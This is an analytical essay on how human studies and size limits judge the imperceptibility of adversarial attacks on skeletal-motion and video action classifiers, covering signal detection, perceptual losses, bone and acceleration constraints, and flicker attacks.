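The hit rate $H$ is the share of altered motions that people call changed, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of exact copies that they call changed. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)=0$ and smaller shares give negative numbers. SMART's hit rate is 0.181, so $z(H) = -0.91$. If people called 5% of the exact copies changed, $z(F)$ would be $-1.64$ and d′ would be $-0.91 - (-1.64) = 0.73$.

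| False alarms on exact copies | d′ for SMART | Would pick the altered motion out of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.41 | 84% |
| 5% | 0.73 | 70% |
| 10% | 0.37 | 60% |
| 20% | −0.07 | 48% |

The last column converts d′ into the score expected if people saw the altered motion and the copy together and had to choose the altered one. Guessing would score 50%. The same 81.9% could therefore come from viewers who can't see the changes at all or from viewers who would usually find them if they had to choose.

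Wang and colleagues don't report the false-alarm rate, but they say that most participants were close to 100% accurate on exact copies, and they discarded the data of anyone below 80%. A participant they kept could therefore have raised false alarms on up to a fifth of the copies, though the average was probably a few per cent. That suggests a d′ of around 0.7 or more, which would mean that participants could tell the altered motions from the originals, but with difficulty.

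The 80% rule removes people who say "changed" too readily, but not people who say it too rarely. Someone who answers "no difference" every time, without looking, scores 100% on the exact copies, stays in the study and raises the headline figure. A few pairs with obvious differences would expose such participants. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) reports an experiment on images that included one such pair in every ten trials and estimated the rates of true and false detection separately. For the smallest changes, people were 51% correct, where guessing would give 50%. Because of the controls, this is good evidence that they saw almost no difference.

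Honest participants can also be too cautious. Nartker and colleagues briefly showed people a cross and added an unexpected red line on one side. Afterwards 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual, yet 63.6% of them correctly guessed which side the line had been on. SMART's participants were looking for differences, so inattention can't explain their misses in the same way. But someone who only faintly suspects that a knee moved oddly may still answer "no difference".

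### The same attack on different classifiers

Attackers can make their changes harder to see if they accept more failures, so a detection result means little without the attack's success rate. Wang and colleagues therefore compared SMART with IAA, a general attack on time series, and CIASA, an attack designed for skeletons. They tuned both to succeed about as often as SMART, and all three fooled the classifier at least 98% of the time. Participants judged 120 pairs of HDM05 motions, 30 from each attack and 30 exact copies. The table gives the share of altered motions in which people saw no difference.

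| Classifier attacked | SMART | IAA | CIASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRNN | 42% | 37% | 32% |
| ST-GCN | 90% | 88% | 90% |
| 2s-AGCN | 81% | 35% | 49% |

How hard SMART is to notice depends on the classifier it attacks, with its result ranging from 42% to 90%. People usually noticed all three attacks when the target was HRNN, which processes the poses in sequence, and seldom noticed any of them when it was ST-GCN, which treats the skeleton as a network of connected joints. Some classifiers evidently fail only after larger or clumsier changes to the motion. Wang and colleagues suspect that the shape of the boundaries between classes is partly responsible, but they don't settle the question.

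SMART's exact figure for 2s-AGCN is 80.83%, the same as its headline result for HDM05. The headline result may therefore cover only attacks on that classifier. The average over the three classifiers would be 71%.

These samples may also be small. Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the 41 people took part in each test. The exact percentages for HRNN match 38, 33 and 29 answers out of 90, which could come from three participants judging 30 pairs each, though multiples of those counts would fit too. With 90 answers per attack, the differences between the three attacks on HRNN could easily be chance, but the gap between SMART's results on HRNN and ST-GCN is far too wide to be chance.

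### Picking the real motion

Cao and colleagues showed participants an original and an altered motion together, and the participants picked the real one only 32.19% of the time. The researchers note that this is "lower than random guessing" and conclude that ISAAC-K confuses people visually. It does seem to confuse them about which motion is real, but people who see no difference should score about 50%, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Even if each of the 80 people had answered only once, guessing would produce a score this low in about one in a thousand studies.

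The participants seem to have seen a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing all their answers would make them right 67.81% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of $\sqrt{2}\,z(0.678) \approx 0.65$, about as high as SMART's if its false-alarm rate were 5%. The result therefore counts against indistinguishability. It also supports naturalness, since people preferred the altered motion about two times in three, which might help an attacker when the inspector has no original for comparison.

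People could also score below 50% without seeing any difference if the real motion was usually on the left and they tended to choose the right. Cao and colleagues don't describe how they arranged the pairs or explain why people would find altered motions more real.

Cao and colleagues found no significant difference between the naturalness ratings for 30 unaltered and 30 altered motions ($p = 0.08$), and they take this as a sign that ISAAC-K preserves naturalness. Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often wrongly conclude from a nonsignificant result that an effect is absent. A p-value above 0.05 can mean that the difference is tiny, or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect a large one.

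Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers first decide how large a difference would matter and then test whether they can rule out anything larger. In the usual version, two groups count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely inside the chosen bounds. Suppose that a difference of up to 0.2 points on the 1-to-5 scale is too small to matter, and consider two ways in which a study could arrive at $p = 0.08$:

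- The researchers compare the average ratings of 30 motions in each group, and these averages have a standard deviation of 0.5. The observed difference is then about 0.23 points, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.44. A difference twice as large as the bound remains possible.
- They compare 2,400 independent ratings in each group, with a standard deviation of 1. The observed difference is about 0.05 points, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.10. The two groups are equivalent.

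Cao and colleagues report neither the difference nor its interval, so readers can't tell which of these cases is closer to theirs. Eighty people rating 60 motions would produce 4,800 ratings, which favours the second case, but ratings from the same person are not independent, so they carry less information than 4,800 independent ratings would.

### Recordings too noisy to judge

Wang and colleagues ran their human tests only on HDM05 and MHAD. They left out two popular collections, the jittery NTU60 and Kinetics. The tracking errors in Kinetics are so bad that people can't find the alterations even when they compare the original and altered motions side by side. *BASAR* also excludes both collections, after a preliminary study in which people could hardly tell whether a motion had been attacked. *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack*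 (2022) reports the same difficulty.

The original jitter is present in both copies, so a program could find the alteration by subtracting one copy from the other, which cancels the jitter. People can't do this by eye, so in signal detection terms the jitter increases the spread of the evidence, and the same alteration gives a smaller d′.

Excluding noisy data is reasonable for comparing attacks, because a test that every attack passes can't rank them. But it leaves a gap in the evidence, because SMART's untargeted attack succeeded on 97.9% of NTU60 motions on average and there are no human labels for any of them. The exclusion also removes the conditions that favour a real attacker. If a surveillance system uses a cheap depth camera, its recordings will jitter, and the jitter can make an alteration indistinguishable in practice.

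When two motions are noisy, people's failure to tell them apart is weaker evidence that the label was kept, because people may not be able to label either one. If nobody can recognise the action in the original, the altered copy keeps a label that viewers couldn't identify in the first place.

Cao and colleagues instead used three collections recorded with Kinect cameras, including NTU60 and NTU120, and rejected HDM05 as outdated and prone to motion-capture artefacts. Their participants therefore judged the kind of recording that Wang and colleagues considered unfit for the purpose. The 32.19% is more striking if people really did tell the motions apart through the jitter. However, jittery originals set a low standard for naturalness, so the similar ratings are less impressive. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human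 Action Recognition*, found on NTU60 that noise can also hide alterations from automatic quality scores.

### What a better test would include

Fazlija and colleagues fixed several of these problems for images in their SCOOTER framework. Participants must first find the modified picture in at least five of six practice pairs. They then rate 50 unaltered and 50 altered pictures on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real", which lets them express mild suspicion. The researchers mix in six attention checks and exclude anyone who fails two.

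The framework uses an equivalence test with bounds of 0.2 points. Fazlija and colleagues set these bounds from how much the average rating of real pictures varied across their first three experiments. They tested six attacks with 346 participants in total, and all six attacks failed the equivalence test. Even for the least noticeable attack, real pictures scored 1.1 points higher than altered ones, more than five times the permitted gap. A study of one attack needs about 50 participants and costs around £215.

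A graded scale would also help in side-by-side tests of motion. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) describes a laboratory test with five grades, from "imperceptible" through "perceptible, but not annoying" to "very annoying". This scale separates seeing a change from being bothered by it. But the altered image was always on the right and participants knew this, so the test gives no false-alarm rate. Making half the pairs exact copies would allow that rate to be measured.

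SCOOTER's participants judge whether a picture has been modified, not what it shows, so label preservation needs a separate test. The most direct approach is free naming, in which people watch one motion, altered or unaltered, and describe the action in their own words before they see any labels. Assistants who don't know which motions are altered then match the descriptions to the dataset's classes. After that, participants could choose from the full list of classes, with "none of these" and "more than one" as options, and say how confident they are.

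When viewers name a motion in their own words, their answers will often be less specific than official classes such as HDM05's sideways walk with crossing feet. Other viewers therefore need to describe the unaltered motions as a baseline. If people say "walking sideways" equally often for the altered and unaltered versions, the alteration hasn't changed what ordinary viewers see.

Researchers would also have to decide in advance the largest drop in recognition they will accept. Suppose people name the right class for 90% of unaltered motions and the limit is a difference of five percentage points. An attack that doesn't affect recognition would then have an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test with about 600 answers each for altered and unaltered motions, or somewhat more if each person gives several. Cao and colleagues' 80 workers, labelling 60 altered motions each, would have given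 4,800 answers for altered motions.

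## Why a limit on size fails for skeletal motion

For skeletal motion, the size of a change is a poor guide to whether people will see it, even though a size limit is much faster and cheaper to check than testing every attack on people. Shuffling the changes among the frames leaves both the L2 and the L-infinity norm the same, because neither depends on the order of the frames. But the order affects what viewers see, since the same set of changes can make a joint glide in one order and shake in another.

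### One centimetre, three ways

Suppose the height of one joint is altered in three seconds of motion recorded at 30 frames a second. In the first version, the joint is 1 cm too high throughout. In the second, it is 1 cm too high and 1 cm too low in alternate frames. In the third, the error varies smoothly between the same two extremes, completing one cycle over the recording.

The acceleration of the change simply adds to the acceleration of the original motion, so one can calculate it separately. For the constant offset, three successive displacements are 1, 1 and 1 cm, and $1 - 2 + 1 = 0$. For the alternating one they are 1, −1 and 1 cm:

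$$\frac{1 - 2(-1) + 1\ \text{cm}}{(1/30\ \text{s})^2} = 0.04\ \text{m} \times 900\ \text{s}^{-2} = 36\ \text{m/s}^2$$

This acceleration is nearly four times that of a falling object and 36 times that of the person's hips when getting up from a chair. At 120 frames a second, the time step is a quarter as long, so the acceleration is 16 times as high.

| Change to one joint | L-infinity | L2 at 30 frames/s | Peak added acceleration at 30 frames/s | At 120 frames/s |
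|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 1 cm | 9.5 cm | 0 | 0 |
| One slow sway | 1 cm | 6.7 cm | 0.04 m/s² | 0.04 m/s² |
| Alternating jitter | 1 cm | 9.5 cm | 36 m/s² | 576 m/s² |

The offset and the jitter have identical norms at either frame rate. Every L2 norm doubles at 120 frames a second because there are four times as many frames. Any limit on these norms that excludes the jitter therefore also excludes the offset.

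Acceleration isn't a perfect measure of visibility either. If a screen shows only every second frame of the 120-frame recording, the jittering joint always appears on the same side, so viewers see a constant offset.

### Why skeletons differ from photographs

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why attacks on motion differ from attacks on images. One is that a skeleton has few numbers to alter. An attack on a photograph can make small changes across 150,528 colour values, but a pose has only 75 coordinates, so each has to change more to have the same combined effect on the classifier.

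The other reason is that viewers are sensitive to errors in how bodies move. Moving one joint without the others stretches a bone or bends a limb, and changing the whole pose in a single frame makes the body twitch. Wang and colleagues conclude that the size of a change does not reliably measure how visible it is, because even a small change can break the dynamics.

A single pose may have 75 coordinates, so three seconds of motion at 30 frames per second would have 6,750. An attack that alters each frame independently can therefore change the motion in many ways, but most of them produce jitter, which viewers notice because they compare each frame with the ones before and after it.

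### What viewers notice in moving bodies

The psychologist Gunnar Johansson showed in 1973 that viewers recognise a walking person from about a dozen points of light attached to the body, as long as the points move. A skeletal recording contains roughly the same information.

People also notice some motion errors more easily than others. In *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, Reitsma and Pollard (2003) added errors to recorded jumps and measured how well people detected them. Viewers detected errors in horizontal velocity more easily than errors in vertical velocity, and added acceleration more easily than added deceleration. A norm ignores the direction and sign of a change, so it misses both differences.

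The most detailed thresholds are for changes in bone length. In *Obscuring Length Changes During Animated Motion*, Harrison, Rensink and van de Panne showed people an arm made of two rods, seen from above, with the hand moving in a circle. Sometimes the rods changed length. The researchers adjusted the size of the change after each answer to find the size that people detected about 75 to 80% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

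| What viewers were doing | Change in length | Threshold | On a 25 cm bone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for a change, always in the same pose | brief increase | 2.7% | 0.7 cm |
| Watching for a change, in unpredictable poses | brief increase | 5.6% | 1.4 cm |
| Counting how often the hand reversed | increase over 4 seconds | 6.9% | 1.7 cm |
| Counting how often the hand reversed | decrease over 4 seconds | 19.7% | 4.9 cm |
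| Counting reversals of a separate dot | increase over 4 seconds | 17.6% | 4.4 cm |
| Counting reversals of a separate dot | decrease over 4 seconds | 23.3% | 5.8 cm |

If a 25 cm forearm slowly grows or shrinks by 3 cm (12%), viewers who are busy counting the hand's reversals will usually notice the growth but not the shrinkage, although both changes have the same norm. Harrison and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they tested 34 more people.

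The same viewer's threshold can also vary several-fold with attention. Participants in a detection test, who know to look for alterations, are probably closer to the 2.7% and 5.6% conditions, while a guard glancing at a monitor may be closer to 20%. Speed has a smaller effect, with the threshold rising from 9.2% to 10.7% when the hand circled faster. This may help SMART's changes go unnoticed, since Wang and colleagues found that it alters the fastest joints most.

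These thresholds are for a bone that changes length once, not for one whose length flickers from frame to frame. Harrison and colleagues found that slower changes are harder to detect, so flicker should be easier to see than their four-second changes, but they didn't test it. They also didn't use a whole body. *Perception of Human Motion with Different Geometric Models* (Hodgins, O'Brien and Tumblin, 1998) found that when people judged whether two motions were the same, their answers depended on whether a stick figure or a fuller body model performed them. *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors* (Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard, 2008) found that people are more sensitive to some errors in jumps when the character looks more human. People may therefore notice an alteration on a realistic figure that they would miss on a stick figure.

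### SMART's perceptual loss

No standard formula predicts how natural a motion will look. *Quality assessment of 3D human animation* (2025) still describes judging generated animation as challenging, and notes that most numerical measures focus on one aspect, such as the skeleton or a particular part of the body. Wang and colleagues built their own measure for SMART by combining three terms. The attack searches for an altered motion that fools the classifier while keeping this "perceptual loss" low:

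$$L_p = 0.3\left(0.6\,\|q'-q\|_2^2 + 0.4\,\|a'-a\|_2^2\right) + 0.7\,\|b'-b\|_2^2$$

Here $q$, $a$ and $b$ are the original joint positions, joint accelerations and bone lengths, and the primed letters are their altered versions. The bracketed terms form the dynamics part. Expanding the brackets gives weights of 0.18 for position, 0.12 for acceleration and 0.7 for bone length.

The position term is the familiar L2 norm, squared. On its own, it can't separate the offset from the jitter. The acceleration term can. If time is counted in frames, the jitter changes the acceleration by 4 cm per frame squared, so the dynamics part for that joint in one frame is

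$$0.6 \times 1^2 + 0.4 \times 4^2 = 7.0,$$

compared with 0.6 for the offset. The attack therefore pays nearly 12 times as much for jitter. The ratio depends on the units. In metres and seconds, the position term would be 0.0001 and the acceleration term 1,296 before weighting, and position would hardly count. The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 don't mean that position matters more than acceleration.

Wang and colleagues match the original acceleration rather than minimise it, because minimising it would smooth away jitter but also flatten a jump or a kick, where high acceleration is part of the action. They also tried including velocity and the third and fourth derivatives of position. Adding the fourth derivative helped slightly, but including consecutive derivatives, such as position, velocity and acceleration together, constrained the search too much.

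The bone-length term compares each frame with the same frame of the original, because tracking errors make bone lengths vary in the original too. However, it barely penalises sideways movement. Moving one end of a 25 cm bone by 1 cm along the bone changes its length by 1 cm, but moving it 1 cm at right angles to the bone changes the length by only 0.02 cm. A joint can therefore shake from side to side with almost no penalty.

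Some joints also matter more than others. The first version, *SMART*, weighted the spine coordinates twice as heavily as the rest because torso shaking had more effect on how natural a motion looked.

### Which version looked most natural

To see what each term contributes, Wang and colleagues compared the full loss with three simpler ones: position alone, position with acceleration, and position with bone length. They drew 50 motions for each study. For each motion, one trial set the full loss against one of the simpler versions, and another set two of the simpler versions against each other. From most to least natural, viewers ranked them as follows:

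1. the full loss
2. position and acceleration
3. position alone
4. position and bone length

Adding acceleration to the position term improved the result, while adding bone length apparently made it worse. Yet bone length has most of the weight in the full loss, which ranked first. A penalty on bone length alone may push the attack towards sideways movements, which then shake because nothing controls the acceleration. An acceleration term would prevent the shaking, so steady bone lengths would then help. This explanation needs testing, because we can't tell from the ranking alone how reliable the gap between the last two places is.

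All three simpler versions bent the spine into an unnatural zigzag, visible even in still frames.

Wang and colleagues then looked at the trials in which viewers preferred motions made with the full loss to those made with the position loss alone. The preferred motions generally had larger changes to the joint positions. If visibility depended only on size, viewers should have preferred the smaller changes.

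The analysis covers only trials that SMART won, so it doesn't measure how often the larger change looks more natural. If SMART's changes were larger in nearly every pair, they would also be larger in the pairs it lost. But the finding shows that a larger change can look more natural than a smaller one, and SMART's first place in the ranking suggests that this was not rare.

### Limits on bones, angles and speeds

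Zheng and colleagues put separate limits on three properties of the body. If $B$ is a bone's length in some frame and $S$ is the distance a joint moves between two frames, the limits on bone length and speed are

$$\frac{|B'-B|}{B} \le 0.01\text{ to }0.03, \qquad \frac{|S'-S|}{S} \le 0.1.$$

The third limit keeps changes in joint angles below 0.1 to 0.2 radians, or about 6 to 12 degrees. Calculating an angle exactly causes numerical trouble when a limb is nearly straight, so Zheng and colleagues use an upper bound instead. For the elbow, this bound adds up how far the shoulder, elbow and wrist have moved, relative to the lengths of the bones between them:

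$$J' = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{shoulder}}| + |\Delta_{\text{elbow}}|}{B_{\text{upper arm}}} + \frac{|\Delta_{\text{elbow}}| + |\Delta_{\text{wrist}}|}{B_{\text{forearm}}}$$

If an elbow between two 25 cm bones is displaced by 1 cm at right angles to both, the bone lengths barely change and $J'$ is 0.08. The change therefore satisfies the bone and angle limits whether the elbow stays displaced or jumps back and forth, and only the speed limit separates the two cases. A constant offset leaves the elbow's speed unchanged, while 1 cm of perpendicular jitter more than doubles it if the elbow was travelling at 30 cm per second.

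Smaller jitter can pass all three limits. A wrist moving at 60 cm per second covers 2 cm per frame. Jitter of 0.45 cm to either side raises its speed by just under 10%, because the sideways movement is at right angles to the forward movement, but adds 16 m/s² of acceleration. A limit on speed doesn't restrict direction, so the wrist can zigzag along its path without going much faster.

The angle bound has the opposite fault, because it can reject a change that makes no difference to the action. Moving the whole skeleton one metre sideways leaves every angle unchanged, but $J'$ for the elbow comes to 16, far over the limit, so the bound is partly a limit on size.

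Despite these gaps, the constraints improve on a plain norm. Zheng and colleagues compared their attack with Carlini and Wagner's, which looks for the smallest L2 change that fools the classifier. In the untargeted setting on NTU60, both attacks fooled the HCN classifier every time.

| Average change | Smallest-L2 attack | Zheng and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 0.278 | 0.330 |
| Bone length | 4.67% | 1.92% |
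| Joint angle (upper bound) | 0.241 radians | 0.099 radians |
| Kinetic energy | 13.0% | 1.65% |

The attack with the smaller norm distorted the bones more than twice as much as the other attack, and the kinetic energy about eight times as much. A size limit of 0.3 would accept the average result of the smaller-norm attack and reject that of the other. Zheng and colleagues judged visibility from their own pictures and videos, without testing viewers, but the comparison matches SMART's ranking.

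### Changing nothing but the bones

Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto (2021), in *Adversarial Bone Length Attack on Action Recognition*, did almost the reverse. Their attack multiplies each bone's length by a factor $\beta$ that stays the same throughout the recording. Starting from the base of the spine, it places each joint $j$ relative to its neighbour $i$:

$$q'_j(t) = q'_i(t) + \beta_{ij}\,\bigl(q_j(t) - q_i(t)\bigr)$$

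Lengthening a forearm by 10% doesn't change any bone's direction in any frame, so the joint angles stay the same. It increases the hand's acceleration relative to the elbow by 10% but adds no jitter.

The attack can adjust only about 30 numbers for the whole recording, which makes it harder but evidently doesn't prevent it from succeeding. On NTU60, with bone lengths allowed to change by up to 10%, it fooled the ST-GCN classifier in just over 10% of cases. With a 50% limit, it succeeded more than half the time. On HDM05, it succeeded in more than 70% of cases with a 10% limit and more than 90% with a 20% limit.

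These changes can move joints a long way. If every bone in a straight, metre-long chain from the base of the spine to a raised hand grows by 10%, the hand moves 10 cm. Someone comparing the two skeletons side by side might well notice, since Harrison and colleagues cite a threshold of 2.9% for the lengths of lines on paper. Someone who sees only the altered motion has little reason to suspect a change, because people's arms differ in length. The attack therefore seems better at keeping the motion natural than at making it indistinguishable from the original, although Tanaka and colleagues relied on their own figures and didn't test viewers on either.

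Their training experiment offers some indirect evidence about whether the original labels still applied. When they trained classifiers on the altered motions with those labels, accuracy on *unaltered* motions improved. If many of the labels had been wrong, accuracy would probably have fallen.

Some labels could still change. Suppose each hand reaches 20 cm inwards from its shoulder to meet the other in a clap. If both arms are 10% shorter and the shoulders stay where they are, each hand stops 2 cm short, leaving a gap of 4 cm.

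### Agreement of direction between frames

Cao and colleagues also limit bone lengths in ISAAC-K, to between 90% and 110% of the original. This range is wide enough for a 25 cm forearm to flick between 22.5 and 27.5 cm in successive frames, so they add a second rule. It compares the direction of the change in each frame, $d_k$, with that in the frame before:

$$\text{agreement} = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(d_{k-1}, d_k) + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

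A constant offset has an agreement score of 1, and alternating jitter has a score of 0. The attack then replaces a fraction $e^{-10 \times \text{agreement}}$ of the current frame's change with the previous frame's change. It replaces almost none of the change at a score of 1 and all of it at a score of 0, so working through the frames in order turns the jitter into a constant offset.

The rule removes direct reversals but lets through other kinds of shaking, because the correction drops off steeply for smaller turns. If the change turns by a right angle in every frame, the score is 0.5 and the attack replaces less than 1% of the change. A joint displaced by 1 cm in a direction that turns this way still gains 18 m/s² of acceleration at 30 frames a second, half as much as in the original example.

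Nor does controlling bones and direction make size irrelevant. When Cao and colleagues raised ISAAC-K's L-infinity limit above 0.4 with both rules in place, viewers' average rating fell below "neutral" on the naturalness scale. (The 0.4 applies to rescaled coordinates, so one can't read it as centimetres.)

### Would a small enough limit solve the problem?

A size limit for motion makes two kinds of error. A limit of 1 cm allows jitter that adds 36 m/s² of acceleration. It also rejects harmless drift, such as a forearm that shortens by 3 cm over four seconds, which viewers busy with another task usually missed. Changing the limit to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

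One could reply that the limit is simply too loose, since no change is visible if it is small enough. That is true, but the required limit may be tiny. Jitter of size $\varepsilon$ at $f$ frames a second adds an acceleration of $4\varepsilon f^2$, so keeping the added acceleration below some value $A$ requires

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{A}{4f^2}.$$

The limit would have to be 0.28 mm at 30 frames a second and 0.017 mm at 120 to add no more than 1 m/s² of acceleration, the same as that of the hips leaving the chair. People may tolerate more added acceleration than that, but the limit would still depend heavily on the frame rate. For comparison, Zheng and colleagues accept bone-length errors of 2.5 to 7.5 mm on a 25 cm bone because of noise in NTU60.

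Such a strict limit would also make tests of classifiers misleading. Researchers might call a classifier robust because it resists every change of a quarter of a millimetre, even though it fails when someone's arms are slightly longer, a smooth, larger change that the test left out. Wang and colleagues similarly describe losses based only on size as overly conservative, and add that a fixed threshold needs manual tuning for each dataset. *SMART* suggests looking instead for a "blind region" of motions, where people can't see the changes. If this region exists, the thresholds for bone length suggest that it extends much further in some directions than in others, so no single value of ε could describe it.

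A very small limit does protect the label. If no joint can move more than a quarter of a millimetre, two clapping hands can't end up more than half a millimetre further apart.

Rules about smoothness give no such protection. Suppose each forearm swings outwards at the elbow by a constant 0.08 radians, less than five degrees. If each palm is 33 cm from the elbow, it moves about 2.6 cm outwards, so the hands stay about 5 cm apart when they should meet. The bones keep their lengths, the angle at each elbow changes by less than the 6 to 12 degrees that Zheng and colleagues allow, and the change adds no shaking. The motion may look natural to viewers, but it no longer shows a clap. The alternating jitter would make the hands shake visibly, but most viewers would probably still call the motion clapping.

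## Why frame-by-frame limits fail for video

Researchers who attack video classifiers often limit the size of pixel changes in each frame, as they would for a photograph. Like a limit on joint positions, this ignores the order of the changes. Changes too faint to see in any single frame can therefore make the whole picture flicker.

### A one per cent flicker

An attacker could take a three-second video at 30 frames a second and brighten every pixel by 1% of its range in the odd frames, then darken it by 1% in the even ones. A 1% change is about 2.6 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, less than a third of the usual 8/255 limit. Each bright-and-dark pair lasts two frames, so the picture flickers at 15 Hz.

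The flicker is stronger on the screen than in the file. A standard display's light output rises roughly as the pixel value to the power of 2.2. For a mid-grey pixel with a value of 0.5, the relative change in light is therefore

$$\frac{\Delta L}{L} \approx 2.2 \times \frac{0.01}{0.5} = 4.4\%.$$

In laboratory tests with large, bright fields, people can detect flicker at about 10 to 20 Hz even when the light varies by roughly 1% or less around its average. The threshold depends on the screen's brightness and size, but 4.4% is well above it, so most viewers should see the flicker.

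If every frame is 1% brighter instead, the L2 and L-infinity norms are the same as before, but the picture is steady. Someone without the original would have no reason to think the video was too bright.

A higher frame rate increases the acceleration of a jittering joint but makes alternating brightness harder to see. At 120 frames a second, the brightness flickers at 60 Hz, which most people see as steady light.

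### Which changes people see

Vision scientists measure sensitivity by showing viewers striped patterns and lowering the contrast until they can no longer see the stripes. They express a pattern's fineness in cycles per degree, the number of light-and-dark pairs in one degree of the visual field. People see fine patterns best when the patterns change slowly, and rapid flicker best when the pattern is coarse. Rapid flicker should therefore be most visible when the whole frame changes brightness, since that is the coarsest possible pattern.

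Legge (1978), in *Sustained and Transient Mechanisms in Human Vision*, showed people striped patterns for between 18 milliseconds and 3 seconds. For the finer patterns, the contrast people needed to see them fell as the display time increased, levelling off at around one second. Fine speckle that stays the same in every frame should therefore be easier to see than speckle that appears in one frame for 33 milliseconds. An attacker can avoid flicker by repeating one pattern throughout the video, but this gives viewers more time to notice the pattern.

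Mantiuk, Hanji and colleagues (2024), in *ColorVideoVDP*, turned findings like these into a program that predicts how visible the differences between two videos are. It first calculates the light that reaches the viewer from a given display at a given distance. It then separates brightness from colour, and splits brightness into a sustained channel for steady patterns and a transient channel for rapid change. After dividing each channel into coarse and fine patterns, it multiplies their contrasts by people's sensitivity to them. The visible difference in each part of the picture is

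$$D = \frac{|C_{\text{altered}} - C_{\text{original}}|^{p}}{1 + C_{\text{mask}}}.$$

Here the $C$ terms are the adjusted contrasts, $p$ is a constant fitted to data, and $C_{\text{mask}}$ measures nearby contrast that the two videos share. This shared contrast makes differences harder to see. A still scene has no rapid change of its own, so nothing in the transient channel hides an added flicker. The same flicker might go unnoticed in a video of a fountain.

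The two colour channels respond only to slow changes. If red rises whenever green falls, so that the total brightness stays constant, a 15 Hz alternation is much harder to see than a brightness flicker of the same size. Red, green and blue also contribute unequally to brightness, with green contributing about ten times as much as blue on a standard display. A size limit does not account for these differences in visibility.

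### The flickering attack

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) uses whole-frame flicker as an attack. It adds the same red, green and blue offsets to every pixel in a frame, with the three values chosen separately for each frame. For a 90-frame video, the attack therefore adjusts only 270 numbers, compared with about 13.5 million for an attack on individual pixels.

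They describe each pattern by its thickness, the average size of the offsets, and its roughness, the average difference between successive frames. If $\delta_{t,c}$ is the offset for colour $c$ in frame $t$, as a fraction of the pixel range, and $T$ is the number of frames, then

$$\text{thickness} = \frac{100}{3T}\sum_{t,c}|\delta_{t,c}|, \qquad \text{roughness} = \frac{100}{3T}\sum_{t,c}|\delta_{t+1,c}-\delta_{t,c}|.$$

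Both are percentages, and the formula for roughness compares the last frame with the first. For a 90-frame video, four simple changes give these values:

| Change | Largest offset | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% brighter throughout | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| One slow sway between 1% brighter and 1% darker | 1% | 0.64% | 0.04% |
| 1% brighter and darker in alternate frames | 1% | 1% | 2% |
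| One white frame in a black video | 100% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

Roughness distinguishes the alternating flicker from the first two changes, but the largest offset doesn't. The obvious white flash scores almost the same as the 1% flicker because both measures average over all the frames. Pony and colleagues use squared versions of the measures when generating a pattern, and the squared thickness of the flash is about 111 times that of the flicker. Roughness also doesn't depend on the frame rate, so it is the same at 15 Hz and at 60 Hz.

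The attack's main target was I3D, a widely used action classifier. The table also includes a second classifier, R(2+1)D.

| Pattern made for | Classifier | Videos misclassified | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One video | I3D | 100% | 1.0% | 0.83% |
| One video | R(2+1)D | 93% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| All videos of one class | I3D | 90.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| Any video | I3D | 93% | 15.5% | 15.7% |

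On I3D, the patterns made for single videos are about as thick as the 1% flicker but less than half as rough, so they must change more gradually on average. On R(2+1)D, they are more than twice as thick as the flicker and about as rough. Whether people can see any of these patterns depends on how fast they change and whether they affect brightness or only colour, which neither thickness nor roughness captures. The universal pattern, which works on any video, shifts colour values by about 40 steps on average, five times the usual limit.

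Pony and colleagues also made two patterns for one video of someone juggling, a video they chose because it was hard to attack. One pattern, made to minimise thickness, was 2.97% thick and 4.84% rough. The other, made to minimise roughness, was 7.45% thick and 2.20% rough. They judge the thicker, smoother pattern less noticeable, which matches SMART's finding that a larger change to a motion can look more natural. A 5% limit on thickness would allow the pattern they judge more noticeable and exclude the other.

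However, they made this comparison by eye themselves. They posted videos but report no test with viewers, and they claim only that the flicker is unnoticeable "in some cases". A later survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), omits that qualification and describes the offset as "practically unnoticed by the human observer".

They also produced the flicker physically with a colour-changing light bulb. I3D correctly recognised a person ironing, then switched to "drawing" while the bulb played a pattern made for that scene. They concede that people can see the universal pattern when the bulb plays it, but suggest that an observer might not connect it with an attack. The correct label in the ironing example is certain because the camera recorded a person actually ironing under real light, so the attack exposes a model error even if people notice the flicker.

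### Quality scores from image processing

Many researchers support their claims about visibility with scores designed for compressed pictures. The simplest, PSNR, depends only on the root-mean-square change. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = -20\log_{10}(\text{root-mean-square change}),$$

in decibels, with higher scores for smaller changes. The constant 1% offset and the 1% flicker both score 40. Another common score, SSIM, compares local structure and gives identical pictures a 1. Mantiuk and colleagues list PSNR, a version of SSIM and the neural-network score LPIPS among the measures that don't model how people see change over time. For video, researchers typically average such scores over the frames.

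Tang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureFool*, add the same pattern to every frame and write that their size limit "ensures human invisibility". In support, they report SSIM above 0.87, average PSNR between about 28.5 and 30.3, and a score for inconsistency between frames. Those PSNR values correspond to root-mean-square changes of 8 to 10 steps. Redgrave and Czajka's forewarned viewers caught over 80% of changes in photographs that were limited to 8 steps, and so had a root-mean-square size of at most 8. Movement may hide some of the pattern in a video, but these scores don't show that it is invisible. Repeating the pattern should also keep the inconsistency score low while giving viewers longer to notice the pattern.

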